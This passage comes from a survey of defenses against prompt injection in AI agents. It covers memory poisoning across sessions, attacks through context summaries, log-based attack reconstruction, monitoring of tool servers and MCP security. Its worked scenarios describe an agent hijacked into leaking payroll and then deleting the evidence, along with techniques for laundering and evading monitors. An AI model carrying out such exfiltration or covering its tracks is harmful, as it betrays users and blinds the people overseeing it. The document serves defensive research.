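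Multi-CaMeL also inherits the branching flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. The two-input design is sound if the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current version may miss some.

### Channels that nobody is monitoring

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems arranged as a tree, where each agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies. Agents that communicate as equals or write to shared storage would need the same separation on every route through which one can influence another, which requires knowing what those routes are.

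METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had communicated through shared infrastructure during the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident the month before. If a message monitor finds no problems, that result applies only to the channels its designers knew about.

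## Protecting memory that lasts between sessions

An agent's memory can carry an attack from one session into another. Suppose the stranger's email, instead of asking for files, says that the company's auditors have a new email address and should get a copy of all financial reports. The agent replies to John as usual and saves a note of the new address. Three weeks later, the user starts a new session and asks the agent to send the quarterly accounts to "the usual people". The agent finds the address in its notes and sends the accounts to the stranger.

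In the first session, the agent only saved a note. In the second, it had permission to send email because the user had asked it to, and it never read the stranger's email. Chu argues that such attacks defeat every defense confined to one session, because each session contains only a normal write or a normal read. A policy on recipients doesn't help much either, since the recipients have to come from memory. To connect the two sessions, the system has to store the note's source along with the note.

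The SpAIware attack also worked across sessions, by planting instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. Rehberger, who found the flaw, reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had blocked the route the app used to send conversations to the attacker's server. He said untrusted websites and documents could still add memories, so a planted memory could still influence later answers.

### Where stored attacks fail

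Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide these attacks into four stages. Hostile text enters the system, the agent stores something derived from it, a later session loads the stored text into the model's context, and the model acts on it. If *N* is the number of attempts, and *N*ₛ, *N*ₗ and *N*ₐ are the numbers stored, loaded and acted on, the overall success rate is

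*N*ₐ/*N* = (*N*ₛ/*N*) × (*N*ₗ/*N*ₛ) × (*N*ₐ/*N*ₗ).

Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. The attacks use three kinds of storage: the agent's memory, files in its workspace, and data kept by connected tools. The attacks are meant to plant a false fact, change a preference, or alter what the agent does. After the first session, the researchers deleted the conversation but kept everything the agent had stored, then started a new session with a harmless request.

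On average, 41.9 percent of attacks succeeded across five models. The shopping results show how differently the models behaved at each stage:

| Model | Stored (%) | Loaded, if stored (%) | Acted on, if loaded (%) | Succeeded overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 50.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 28.4 |
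| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5 | 98.7 | 68.8 | 66.2 |

GLM-5.1 and Llama had fairly similar overall rates. GLM-5.1 usually didn't store the hostile text, but it acted on any that was later loaded. Llama stored nearly all of it and later ignored most of it. GLM-5.1 would probably do much worse if a less careful agent could write to the same store.

In 71.3 percent of the attacks that failed at the storage stage, the model explicitly refused. Most failures to load (79.4 percent) happened because the agent never searched its memory. Attacks that failed at the last stage most often did so because the model kept to its existing criteria for the decision (52.7 percent). Storage that the system loads automatically was the most dangerous kind because its contents always reached the model, compared with about half the time for storage that the agent had to search.

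Attacks that used false facts succeeded 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent for changes to the agent's actions and 6.8 percent for changed preferences. The auditors' address is a false fact, so the first figure is the most relevant to that example. However, the first session in these tests began with an adversarial request, and a model might be more or less willing to store something it finds in an email.

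Xie and colleagues also tested four models that detect prompt injection. They flagged at most 14.8 percent of attacks in the first session and at most 36.2 percent when the stored text reappeared. A new address for the auditors contains nothing for such a model to detect. ChannelGuard's memory check would have the same problem because it looks for known attack phrases.

### Sharing a store

An attacker may be able to plant a memory entry just by talking to an agent that several people use. If several agents share a memory store, an agent that reads email can write an entry that an agent with access to payments later acts on.

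Giving each user and each application a separate store prevents much of this. It also prevents accidental leaks, like the medical history that reached the travel app. But agents that work together need some shared memory, and Chu lists access control for it among the open problems. Separate stores also wouldn't help with the auditors' address, because the same user's agent wrote the note and read it.

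### Keeping hostile text out of the agent's context

An agent could ask the user before saving anything, but the note about the auditors would look reasonable to a user who hadn't seen the email. Limiting what the agent reads may be safer. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for working memory, the context an agent builds up during one task. In the paper's tests without a defense, attacks succeeded more often the longer the hostile text stayed in that context. On tasks with four tool calls, 60.5 percent of attacks succeeded if the text arrived with the first call, but 15.4 percent if it arrived with the second.

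AgentSys handles each tool call as follows:

1. Before the call, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker agent, which fills in those fields. The worker doesn't receive the user's request or the earlier conversation.
3. If the worker wants to use another tool that could change or send something, a validator model compares the call with the user's request. The validator reads the list of calls so far but no tool output.
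4. If the validator refuses, another model removes anything resembling an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.
5. The main agent receives the completed fields, and the system discards the worker's context.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.7 to 0.8 percent. It completed 64.4 percent of tasks, about the same as without a defense. In the same comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.0 percent of tasks. Separate contexts accounted for most of AgentSys's security, since only 2.2 percent of attacks succeeded without the validator and the cleaning step. Removing those two parts also lowered task completion to 56.1 percent. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

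An automated attacker that kept rewriting its text raised the success rate to 2.1 percent overall and 6.9 percent in banking. The attacks probably got through in the fields that workers return to the main agent. Wen and colleagues call these fields "schema-validated", but the main agent checks only that the reply is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, so a worker can add fields that nobody requested. Even a strict check would accept the stranger's address, because it is a real email address in the right field. Wen and colleagues did not test memory that lasts between sessions. AgentSys would leave less raw text for an agent to save, but anything that got through could still end up in the agent's notes.

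### Comparing entries with each other

A-MemGuard, a 2025 design by Wei, Yang and colleagues, compares the reasoning that related memory entries would lead to and treats an entry that departs from the others as a likely attack. It then stores a lesson about the mistake in a second memory, which the agent consults before acting. Chu reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95 percent of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15 percent.

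This works only while genuine entries outnumber malicious ones. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), it fails against FARMA, an attack that floods the store with forged entries until they become the consensus. The paper promotes a competing defense, but its objection follows from the design of this one. The auditors' address could also get through without flooding if the store had no other entry about the auditors to compare it with.

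### Recording what an entry came from

A digital signature can show who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. It wouldn't expose the false address, because the agent itself wrote that note. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore records both who signed each new entry and which earlier material went into it.

MemLineage gives each entry a distrust level from 0, for trusted material, to 3, for outside content. It also estimates how strongly each source *p* influenced a new entry *c*, as a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. The new entry gets the highest distrust level among the sources whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

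*u*(*c*) = max {*u*(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ}.

The note about the auditors comes almost entirely from the stranger's email, so it gets level 3. When the agent later tries to send the accounts, a gate checks which entries supplied the arguments. It can block the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entry and let the agent try again. It can also replace the address with one from a trusted source, if there is one.

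MemLineage's main weakness is its estimates of influence. If no source exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. A hostile source's estimated influence can also shrink as an agent summarizes its own summaries. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30 percent lower than the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth entry would lose its connection to the hostile source. The simplest setting avoids this by giving full weight to everything in the context, but MemLineage then treats many harmless notes as untrusted, for the same reason that information-flow labels spread.

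Ouyang and Hou report that no attacks succeeded against MemLineage in their main tests, which covered three kinds of memory poisoning. Signatures alone stopped only one of the three. These tests used scripted behavior instead of a real model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but give little evidence of how well a model would estimate influence. A further test used a real model but covered only six AgentDojo banking cases. Without a defense, one attack succeeded under normal conditions and all six succeeded in a deliberately vulnerable setup, where MemLineage stopped them all.

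### Limiting what an entry may authorize

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that attackers can make untrusted content look trusted, which the paper calls laundering. An agent may rewrite hostile text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. If *D*(*x*) is the authority that a defense gives to entry *x*, and τ is now any sequence of these changes, a sound defense needs

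*D*(τ(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*).

Laundering, such as passing untrusted content through a trusted tool, must never increase a memory entry's authority. Louck's design, TMA-NM, labels each entry when the agent writes it, according to the channel the content arrived through. Anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if its input was untrusted. The agent can still read untrusted entries and use them in answers, but if one supplies the key value, such as a recipient, in a consequential action, the action needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

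Louck tested this on eight models against four other approaches:

| Defense | Direct attacks succeeded (%) | Laundered attacks succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging an entry by its content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracing sources, as in MemLineage | 0 | 47 |
| Labels within one session, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

Louck built the stand-ins for the other designs, and the stand-ins' rules largely determined these results. The one for CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so it couldn't have stopped any of the attacks. The one for MemLineage loses the link to hostile text when an agent rewrites that text, though MemLineage's simplest setting should preserve the link.

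TMA-NM's scores of zero in the main test also follow from its rule, because the test gave it the true origin of every entry. A more realistic test used Mem0, an existing memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without TMA-NM and in none with it. An exhaustive check of a small model with three entries and two sessions found no way around the rule, assuming the labels are correct.

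The system has to determine which entry supplied a value. Some of Louck's tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. The two confirmations could also be hard to get, for example if a company announces its auditors' new address in a single email. The user would then have to decide. Louck hasn't measured how often two independent sources are available. The design doesn't cover memory shared between agents.

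### When an agent summarizes a long conversation

Agents also rewrite their memory within a session. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can change what an agent is allowed to do.

Progent writes its policy from the latest user message. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the resulting summary as a user message. If Progent writes a policy at that point, it treats the summary as the user's own words.

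In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about their spending in March, and one transaction contains text instructing the agent to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. But when the session is compacted into a summary, the summary lists the payment as unfinished work, so the next policy allows it. In tests where GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, after compaction 31 of 100 attacks succeeded with Progent and 33 succeeded without Progent.

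Progent normally writes one policy per session, and a summary can't affect that policy. The researchers changed it to write a policy for each request, because with a single policy the agent completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. The failure therefore occurred in a modified version of Progent, but users who make several requests in a session would need that modification.

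When newer models wrote summaries, they usually marked hostile instructions as suspicious, and the resulting policies rarely included the attacker's account. The models did much worse with data that contained no instructions. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that listed a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the user's own messages never allowed payment to the account in the notice, but policies based on the summary allowed it in 91 percent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 percent with another.

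Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that left out the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because they didn't restrict the recipient.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that a system allows an action based on a legitimate record, and *p*ₐ the probability that it allows one based on a forgery. For a system that only reads text, with no separate record of who wrote it,

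*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ),

where TV measures how different the texts containing legitimate and forged records are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. If an attacker's notice looks exactly like a real one, the system must accept both equally often.

Their solution marks each user message with a cryptographic code when it arrives and keeps an unchanged copy outside the summary. Progent receives all the messages in order, or nothing if any message is missing or altered. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked episodes, no attack succeeded with this arrangement, while seven succeeded when Progent read the summary.

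Labeling the summary as tool output also stopped every attack in that test. The agent completed 18 tasks with labeling alone and 19 with labeling plus the full solution. But with labeling alone, Progent has no access to the user's earlier messages. In the rent example, a policy based only on the last request never restricted the recipient. Neither approach can verify that a document is genuine when the user asks the agent to take the account number from it.

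OpenAI has made a related change to the model that reviews actions in Codex. Since October 15, 2026, this reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. The researchers tested both versions with saved summaries they had edited to present a payment to the attacker as the user's request. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the new one approved none.

### ClawMMU: a proposal for combining these checks

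Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose a single monitor for everything that enters or leaves the model's context. The name refers to the memory management unit, the hardware that checks whether a program may use a given part of a computer's memory. Each piece of content gets a label with its owner, the tasks and sessions that may use it, its sources, and what it may authorize. For the false address, the monitor would act at four points:

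1. When the agent reads the stranger's email, the monitor labels it as evidence, which the model may read but which can't authorize anything.
2. When the agent saves its note, the note gets the same label. Only the owner can raise it.
3. When a later session loads the note, the monitor checks whether the owner has since withdrawn trust in any of its sources.
4. When the agent tries to send the accounts, the monitor traces the recipient's address to the email and blocks the call unless the owner approves it.

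The third check uses a counter for each source. If the user reports the email as fraudulent, the email's counter increases, and every note derived from the email becomes invalid because it recorded the old number. This also invalidates copies that the system can't easily find and delete. The counters are stored outside saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint doesn't make the note valid again. According to Hu and colleagues, MemLineage and TMA-NM have no such way to withdraw trust from derived notes.

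ClawMMU also treats a value as untrusted if it can't trace the value's origin, while TMA-NM allows an action if it finds no untrusted entry behind the key value. ClawMMU is therefore safer against disguised values but probably more disruptive. It treats everything the model writes as untrusted, so the agent would need the owner's approval to use the address even from an accurate note about the real auditors.

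Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, and the paper reports no tests. The researchers plan to measure attack success, delays, and how often the owner has to approve an action. The design doesn't guarantee that secrets stay secret, and its last check covers only what the software treats as an action. To stop an attack like SpAIware, the software would also have to treat loading an image from a web address as an action.

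## Detecting attacks from records of activity

Most of the defenses described so far allow or block an action before it happens, but some attacks will get past them. Records of what the agent did can then help a security team notice the attack, find where it began and limit the damage.

### What each record contains

The agent's software can record the user's requests, the model's input and output, each tool call with its arguments and result, and messages between agents. The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which network addresses they contacted. Services such as the email provider and the cloud drive often keep their own logs.

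None of these records covers a whole attack. In a test scenario built by Cai and colleagues, one agent read a hostile web page and passed the page's instructions to a planning agent. A third agent then wrote a script, and a fourth ran commands that read a private login key and sent it to an outside address. The agents' log contains the web page and the messages, but it may not contain everything the script or commands did. The operating system's log contains the key file and the outside address, but not the web page where the attack began.

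*AgentSight* (2025) proposes monitoring agents with eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. These programs can intercept an agent's encrypted network traffic, which reveals what it was trying to do, and observe the requests its software makes to the operating system.

Complete records also include every password and private email that the agent has read. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and restricting access to the logs.

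### Reconstructing the stranger's attack

For the errand with John's email and the annual report, the combined records of a successful attack might look like this:

| Time | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Agent | The user asks for a reply to John with the annual report attached |
| 9:00:04 | Agent | A mailbox search returns emails from John and a stranger |
| 9:00:09 | Drive | The agent's token opens the annual report |
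| 9:00:12 | Drive | The same token opens the payroll |
| 9:00:15 | Email | The agent sends the annual report to John |
| 9:00:17 | Email | The agent sends the payroll to an outside address |
| 9:00:19 | Email | The agent deletes the stranger's email and the message it sent at 9:00:17 |

The drive's log contains two ordinary file requests with a valid token. The email log contains two ordinary messages and some deletions. The operating system on the user's computer recorded only encrypted connections to two approved services.

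An investigator can start with the outside address and work backward. The address isn't in the user's request but is in the stranger's email, so the attack probably began there. Working forward from that email shows that the attack may have affected the payroll, the outgoing message and the deleted emails. The agent deleted the stranger's email from the mailbox, as in Wu and colleagues' attack, so the investigator needs a copy of the log that the agent can't change.

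Matching an address like this is good evidence of what influenced the model, but not proof. It is also slow when a person has thousands of events to read.

### AScope: connecting the two layers

Cai and colleagues automate this work with AScope, which they first published in March 2026 and later revised to test newer models. It works as follows:

1. It collects events from the agents and from the operating system, matches them by time, and joins them in one graph. The graph's nodes are agents, programs, files and network addresses.
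2. A language model searches messages, tool results and files for sensitive items such as passwords and contact details.
3. AScope gives each event a risk score, which is higher if the event involves sensitive items, a risky type of operation or an untrusted destination.
4. It follows the graph backward from an event to find the chain that led to it, and adds up the scores along the chain.
5. A supervisor model reviews the highest-scoring chains. It checks whether they fit the user's request, send sensitive data somewhere untrusted, or give an agent more authority than it should have.

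If *w*(*e*ᵢ) is the risk of event *e*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ is its time and *t*ₘ is the time of the last event, the score of a chain is

Σ γ^(*t*ₘ − *t*ᵢ) *w*(*e*ᵢ),

where γ is at most 1. When γ is below 1, older events count for less. This helps AScope ignore unrelated history, but it would also make an attack through stored memory harder to detect, since weeks can pass between the hostile email and the theft.

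The researchers first tested AScope on records of 645 AgentDojo runs that contained planted hostile instructions. It flagged 284 of the 288 runs where the attack had succeeded (98.6 percent) and 81 of the 357 where it had failed (22.7 percent). AlignmentCheck, an existing detector that used the same records and the same model, flagged the same number of successful attacks but only 35 of the failed ones (9.8 percent).

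A security team might also want to know about failed attacks, so some of those 81 false positives could be useful. But every run contained an attack, so the test doesn't measure the false alarm rate for ordinary work. AgentDojo also has no operating-system records, which are the main thing AScope adds.

The second test did include them. Cai and colleagues built ten attack scenarios and labeled the malicious nodes and paths by hand. AScope found at least one malicious path in every scenario, but only 13 of the 23 paths in total, partly because it sometimes merged paths that met at the same node. It found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and wrongly flagged two others. Removing parts of AScope showed how much each one contributed:

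| Version | Malicious nodes found (%) | Flagged nodes that were malicious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AScope | 76.4 | 96.5 |
| Without the supervisor model's review | 72.0 | 90.9 |
| Without the search for sensitive items | 70.9 | 55.9 |
| Without the graph | 20.8 | 23.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from connecting the events. A model given the raw logs and the same instructions did badly, while removing the final review made little difference.

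These results suggest that AScope is better at detecting an attack than at identifying all the malicious nodes involved. A response team that relied on its list would have missed almost a quarter of them. The test also covered just ten scenarios, none of which contained only harmless activity, so the false alarm rate with both kinds of records is still unknown.

Analyzing one scenario, with about 2,000 log entries, took 52 seconds and 9,430 tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 197 seconds and 17,530 tokens with Qwen3.7 Max. Building the graph took less than 0.02 seconds, and the language models took nearly all the remaining time.

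### AgentArmor: treating the record as a program

AScope analyzes an attack after it has left traces. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that checks the agent's activity record before each tool call runs. The system treats the record as a program and analyzes it with methods engineers use to find bugs in code.

AgentArmor builds a dependency graph with separate nodes for the user's request, each tool result, each tool the agent chooses and each argument it supplies. If a user asks the agent to email a reminder to the attendees of a meeting, an arrow runs from the request to the choice of the email tool. Another runs from the tool result containing the attendees' addresses to the "recipient" argument. A registry adds effects missing from the activity record, such as the new folder created when a tool copies a code repository to the computer.

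Each node also gets a low, medium or high level for secrecy, *C*, and for trustworthiness, *I*. These levels combine in the same way as FIDES's labels. For every arrow from *a* to *b*, AgentArmor then requires that

*C*(*a*) ≤ *C*(*b*) and *I*(*a*) ≥ *I*(*b*).

In the errand, the decision to open the payroll depends on the stranger's untrusted email, so AgentArmor could block it. AgentArmor could still allow the reply to John, which depends on the user's request. Its labels spread less than FIDES's because it tries to identify which text actually influenced each call.

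Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can target the language model that makes this judgment, because it reads the raw tool results. If the stranger's email led the model to treat the payroll as part of the user's request, the arrow would start from the wrong node and the check would pass. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might bypass the analysis this way, although elsewhere they call AgentArmor insensitive to adaptive attacks. They report no test of an attack designed to mislead the model.

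AScope has a similar weakness, since its models also read text that an attacker may have written. But its graph comes mostly from recorded events, so even if hostile text got a model to overlook a password, it couldn't remove the network connection from the operating system's log.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared AgentArmor with other defenses on AgentDojo:

| Defense | Attacks succeeded (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Running time (s) |
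|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 73 | – |
| AgentArmor | 3 | 72 | 20.9 |
| Progent | 2 | 64 | 11.2 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 48 | 46.7 |

AgentArmor has the advantage of hardly affecting ordinary tasks. SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, did slightly better on both measures, but developers have to retrain the model to use that approach.

In a separate table covering nine kinds of attack, AgentArmor reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate from 28 to 4 percent, with a false positive rate of 2 percent, compared with 8 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The same table lists a task completion rate of 72 percent without attacks and 48 percent with them. AgentArmor ends the whole task when it detects an attack, so a stranger could stop the agent from replying to John by sending an email that triggers the check.

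Most of the successful attacks occurred when users had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. Randori also failed on this kind of request. Developers can set AgentArmor to refuse all instructions found in documents, which stops more attacks but also blocks legitimate tasks.

### SHIELD: noticing when a tool server changes

A tool server can also behave safely while developers test it and become malicious later. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites postmark-mcp, a published package that had 15 clean versions before an update made it send the data it processed to an unauthorized destination.

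In their model of this attack, the server returns the honest result *r*ₜ until call *N* and an altered result *A*(*r*ₜ) from then on. Their defense, SHIELD, learns what normal results look like from the early calls in a session. It checks later results in three stages:

1. Simple rules look for missing fields, unexpectedly empty results and a few known warning signs.
2. Statistical checks compare numbers, fields, record counts and timing with the earlier results.
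3. A language model compares the result with an earlier example and with the user's task.

If a check finds a serious enough problem, SHIELD gives the agent an error instead of the result. The main results rely on the first two stages, which take milliseconds and don't call a model.

The researchers tested six models on 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer included the server's false information. SHIELD lowered the average success rate from 69.5 to 42.7 percent, but its effect depended on what the server changed:

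| What the hostile server does | Succeeded without SHIELD (%) | Succeeded with SHIELD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes privacy or safety notes | 90.8 | 43.1 |
| Withholds restrictions on how to handle data | 94.3 | 40.0 |
| Reverses the meaning of a result | 87.9 | 38.3 |
| Changes values gradually | 77.1 | 40.5 |
| Returns real data about the wrong company or item | 90.6 | 74.0 |

The last attack is hard to detect because the data is genuine and has the usual format. In code repositories, where normal results vary a lot, SHIELD lowered the overall rate only from 70.0 to 64.7 percent.

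Even without SHIELD, attempts to steal data succeeded less often. In the attack closest to a cross-application theft, the server collected secrets a piece at a time over several calls. Without SHIELD, this attack never worked on GPT-5, but it worked in 54.8 percent of sessions with Claude Opus 4.8. SHIELD reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 to 39.3 percent.

SHIELD might not have caught postmark-mcp, because it reads only what a server returns. A server can copy an email to an attacker and still return a normal confirmation. Detecting the copy would require network records from wherever the server runs. A server that is hostile from its first call could also lead SHIELD to classify malicious behavior as normal. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to SHIELD, or tasks with irreversible actions.

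SHIELD's false positive rate averaged 7.7 percent, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If errors are independent, though, a session with ten harmless calls would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Ten attacks in a million actions

Even a much more accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Imagine a company whose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of malicious actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces

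0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms, and

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, a thousandth of what it was. None of the systems above has shown a rate close to that.

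False alarms also limit automatic blocking. A company that blocked every flagged action would stop 10,000 legitimate actions a day to prevent ten attacks. That could be worthwhile if each attack would leak the payroll and each mistake only delayed a web search. But employees would probably look for ways around a system that interrupted their work that often.

A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 100 false alarms and still catch nearly all the attacks. In practice, though, two detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a first payment to a new supplier, because it is unusual by almost any measure. Automatic responses therefore make the most sense when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as a short delay before an email goes to a new address. Shutting down an agent that runs the company's payments should require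 stronger evidence.

Detectors also need time to learn what is normal. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before adjusting detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Those agents keep running while the data is collected, so they need limits on their tool calls.

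### What to do after an alarm

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend acting on four fronts at once:

- **Credentials:** Revoke the agent's credentials and end its sessions. This matters most when an attacker has copied a login token, as in the DeepSeek attack, because stopping the agent wouldn't stop the attacker.
- **Outgoing traffic:** Block it. In the errand, the payroll left through the approved email service, so blocking unfamiliar addresses at the firewall wouldn't be enough.
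- **Tools:** Turn off the agent's tools and freeze its state. This stops further actions and preserves the context and memory for investigators.
- **Data:** Restrict access to data and record more activity.

They would also have software automatically suspend any agent that crosses a set threshold. AWS's *Agentic security*, a post by Rittenhouse, adds that other cases need human judgment.

Revoking credentials is difficult. According to slides from AWS (2026), AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use. Responders then can't tell what an attacker could have reached, how to cut off access, or which part of the business would stop working if they did. Revocation is even harder when agents share credentials, because revoking one agent's access also stops the others.

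The next job is to undo the damage, as far as possible:

| What the agent did | What responders can do |
|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a file | Restore it from an earlier version or a backup |
| Changed a setting or saved a false memory | Restore the setting, and remove the memory and anything derived from it |
| Leaked a password or key | Replace it, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse earlier use |
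| Made a payment | Ask the bank to recover it, which may fail |
| Sent out a private file | Ask the recipient to delete it, with no way to make sure |
| Unlocked a door | Lock it again, which doesn't help if someone has already entered |

Restoring files works only if the attack hasn't reached the backups. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't access. Restoring everything to its state before the attack would also erase legitimate work done since. A graph like AScope's could help responders undo only the changes that resulted from the hostile email, but any changes missing from the graph would remain.

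Restoring a backup cannot undo a payroll leak, so irreversible actions like this must be stopped before they finish. The stranger's attack took less than 20 seconds, but AScope needed at least 52 seconds to analyze a scenario, so it would have raised the alarm too late. If the email service held messages to new recipients for a few minutes, the alarm could arrive in time to cancel the message, but the hold would also delay every legitimate first email.

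## Who applies the controls in a shared ecosystem

A delay on emails to new recipients is easy to describe, but somebody has to add it. The email provider could, and so could the company that makes the agent application. The developer of some other tool that the agent uses could not, even if that tool turned out to be the source of the attack. An agent system usually combines software from several organizations, and each can observe and control only part of it:

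| Party | What it can observe | What it can enforce | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the agent application | The user's request, every tool description, and the calls that pass through its software | Which tools load, which calls run, and when the user has to approve | The code of tools on other companies' servers |
| Tool's developer | The tool's code and the arguments it receives | Logins, checks on arguments, and logs | The user's request, and what the agent read in other applications |
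| Registry that lists or distributes tools | Each submitted version, its description and its publisher | Which tools to list, label or remove | What a tool does once people use it |
| Maker of the operating system or browser | Programs, files and network connections, or the site a page came from | Which of these a program or page may use | Whether an action fits the user's request |
| Organization deploying the agent | Its own accounts and logs | Which tools, versions and credentials each agent gets | The internal workings of products it buys |

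The postmark-mcp package turned malicious after 15 clean versions, so a registry that reviewed any of those 15 would have found nothing wrong. If the tool's description stayed the same, nothing would have prompted the agent application to ask the user for approval again. An organization that had pinned an earlier version, meaning it had set its software to keep using that release, would have avoided the malicious update but also missed any later security fixes.

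### Where existing defenses act

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks on MCP systems by where a defender can stop them. The six layers are the model's provider, the host (the agent application), the client software that connects to MCP servers, the servers, the network connection, and the registry and supply chain. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point where a defender has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer, where someone can limit the damage if the first defense fails.

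For a tool that turns malicious after approval, the registry is the primary layer and the host is the secondary one. The registry can examine only what the publisher submits, and the malicious behavior may not appear until the tool runs. The scheme assigns these layers by who controls each part of the system, not by test results or how common each attack is. It has no separate layer for the operating system, the browser or the deploying organization.

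They then compared the attacks with 13 defenses built for MCP. A defense "covers" an attack if it could detect, block or limit it, even if nobody has tested whether it does. By this generous standard, 11 of the 13 cover hostile instructions in tool descriptions. None covers hostile messages that one agent passes to others, or attacks that redirect an agent's sequence of tool calls. Many cross-application attacks work in one of these two ways. CaMeL and Progent do address redirected tool calls but aren't among the 13, so the gap is in products and prototypes made for MCP rather than in research as a whole.

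The paper's percentages for each layer are less reliable, because they don't match its attack-by-attack table. ToolHive, a product for deploying MCP servers, covers every registry attack according to one table and none according to the other. The paper also describes the registry as one of the best protected layers and later as underdefended. But both tables show little coverage of the host and the network connection. In the layer table, no defense covers more than 38 percent of the attacks on the host.

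Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers tend to build defenses where tools are easiest to inspect. They recommend more work on the host, such as policy checks, narrower permissions and better logs. That makes sense for cross-application attacks, because the host handles the user's request and the calls to both applications. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, one server changed how an agent used another server's messaging tool, and the messaging server received an ordinary call.

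### Servers open to the internet

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, and others run as web services that anyone may be able to reach. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, scanned for the web services four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 working servers, and ran a full set of tests on 414 of them. The tests led to 68 reports of security flaws, which Padilla had checked by hand. The search service Censys had found more than 21,000 such servers in May, so the study covers a small part of the total.

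Of the tested servers, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access to an account. Some of these used fixed tokens or keys instead, so the share open to everyone was smaller. Only one scan counted the servers whose tools worked without any credentials, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23 percent.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands for anyone who asked. The count is based on the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and one server can offer several such tools, so 687 is not the number of dangerous servers.

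One reported flaw was in a document-processing server whose tool fetched pages from any address. Padilla gave it an internal address where Amazon's cloud provides credentials to its own machines. An outsider can't reach that address, but the server could try to on the outsider's behalf, which makes the server a confused deputy. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.3. Padilla concluded that an attacker could get the credentials, but deliberately didn't retrieve any. The delay alone shows only that the server tried to connect. The fix was to limit the tool to approved sites.

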